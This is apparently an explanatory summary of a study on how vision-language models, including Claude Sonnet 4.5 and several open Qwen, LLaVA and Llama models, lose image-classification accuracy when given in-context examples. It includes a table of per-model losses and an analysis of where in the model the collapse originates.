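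Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on small photographs fell from 88% with no examples to 12% with four, then partly recovered with eight. Three other commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Nova Lite and Amazon Nova Pro, stayed steady on the same test. The collapse was also specific to the task, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no mistakes on simple geometric shapes.

This curve comes from a single run with 24 to 40 test images. The 76-point fall is too large to be explained by which images were sampled, but a different choice of examples might have changed the result. The score of 12% is below chance, so the model was not merely guessing. Among the open models that fell below chance, more than 90% of the outputs were not valid labels, so misread or badly formatted answers could also account for part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's fall.

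Rostami also tested 11 open models. The table covers the eight with results on all three image sets. It gives each model's loss in points when the number of examples rose from zero to 16 for the two Qwen2-VL models and from zero to 8 for the others. Each name ends with the model's approximate parameter count in billions.

| Model | Shapes | Photographs | Clothing | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
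| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0 | 0 | −5 | −1.7 | 0 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 0 | 7 | 8 | 5.0 | 8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1 | 17 | 11 | 9.7 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 20 | 28 | 56 | 34.7 | 56 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 72 | 68 | 0 | 46.7 | 72 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 56 | 50 | 53 | 53.0 | 56 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 55 | 60 | 55 | 56.7 | 60 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 60 | 59 | 75 | 64.7 | 75 |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen2-VL-2B have the same worst loss, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost much less on shapes and photographs than on clothing, while Qwen2-VL-2B lost at least 50 points on all three image sets. Only the average score reflects this difference. LLaVA-OneVision has a better average than Llama but a worse maximum. Its average makes it look more robust than it is, because it scored only 16% on clothing before seeing any examples and so could not fall much there.

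Larger models did not reliably hold up better. The largest one collapsed and SmolVLM-2B did not, although within each Qwen generation the 7-billion-parameter model did much better than the smaller one. Rostami attributes the differences to how developers trained the models to follow instructions. This is plausible, but the study did not vary that training. It only showed that size and design do not fully explain the differences.

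The clearest evidence about the cause comes from Qwen2-VL-2B, which kept producing valid labels as its accuracy fell. On photographs, a single example reduced its accuracy from 94% to 43%, and 83% of its answers repeated that example's label. Rostami also tested whether the model could learn made-up labels for the shapes from 16 examples, and it scored 39%. Training a small add-on to the component that passes image information to the language model raised the score to 91% and also removed the collapse with ordinary labels. An add-on in the first third of the language model raised the score to 96%, but one of similar size in the last third reduced it to 8%. The collapse therefore seems to come from how the model combines the examples with the new image, before the layers that produce its answer.
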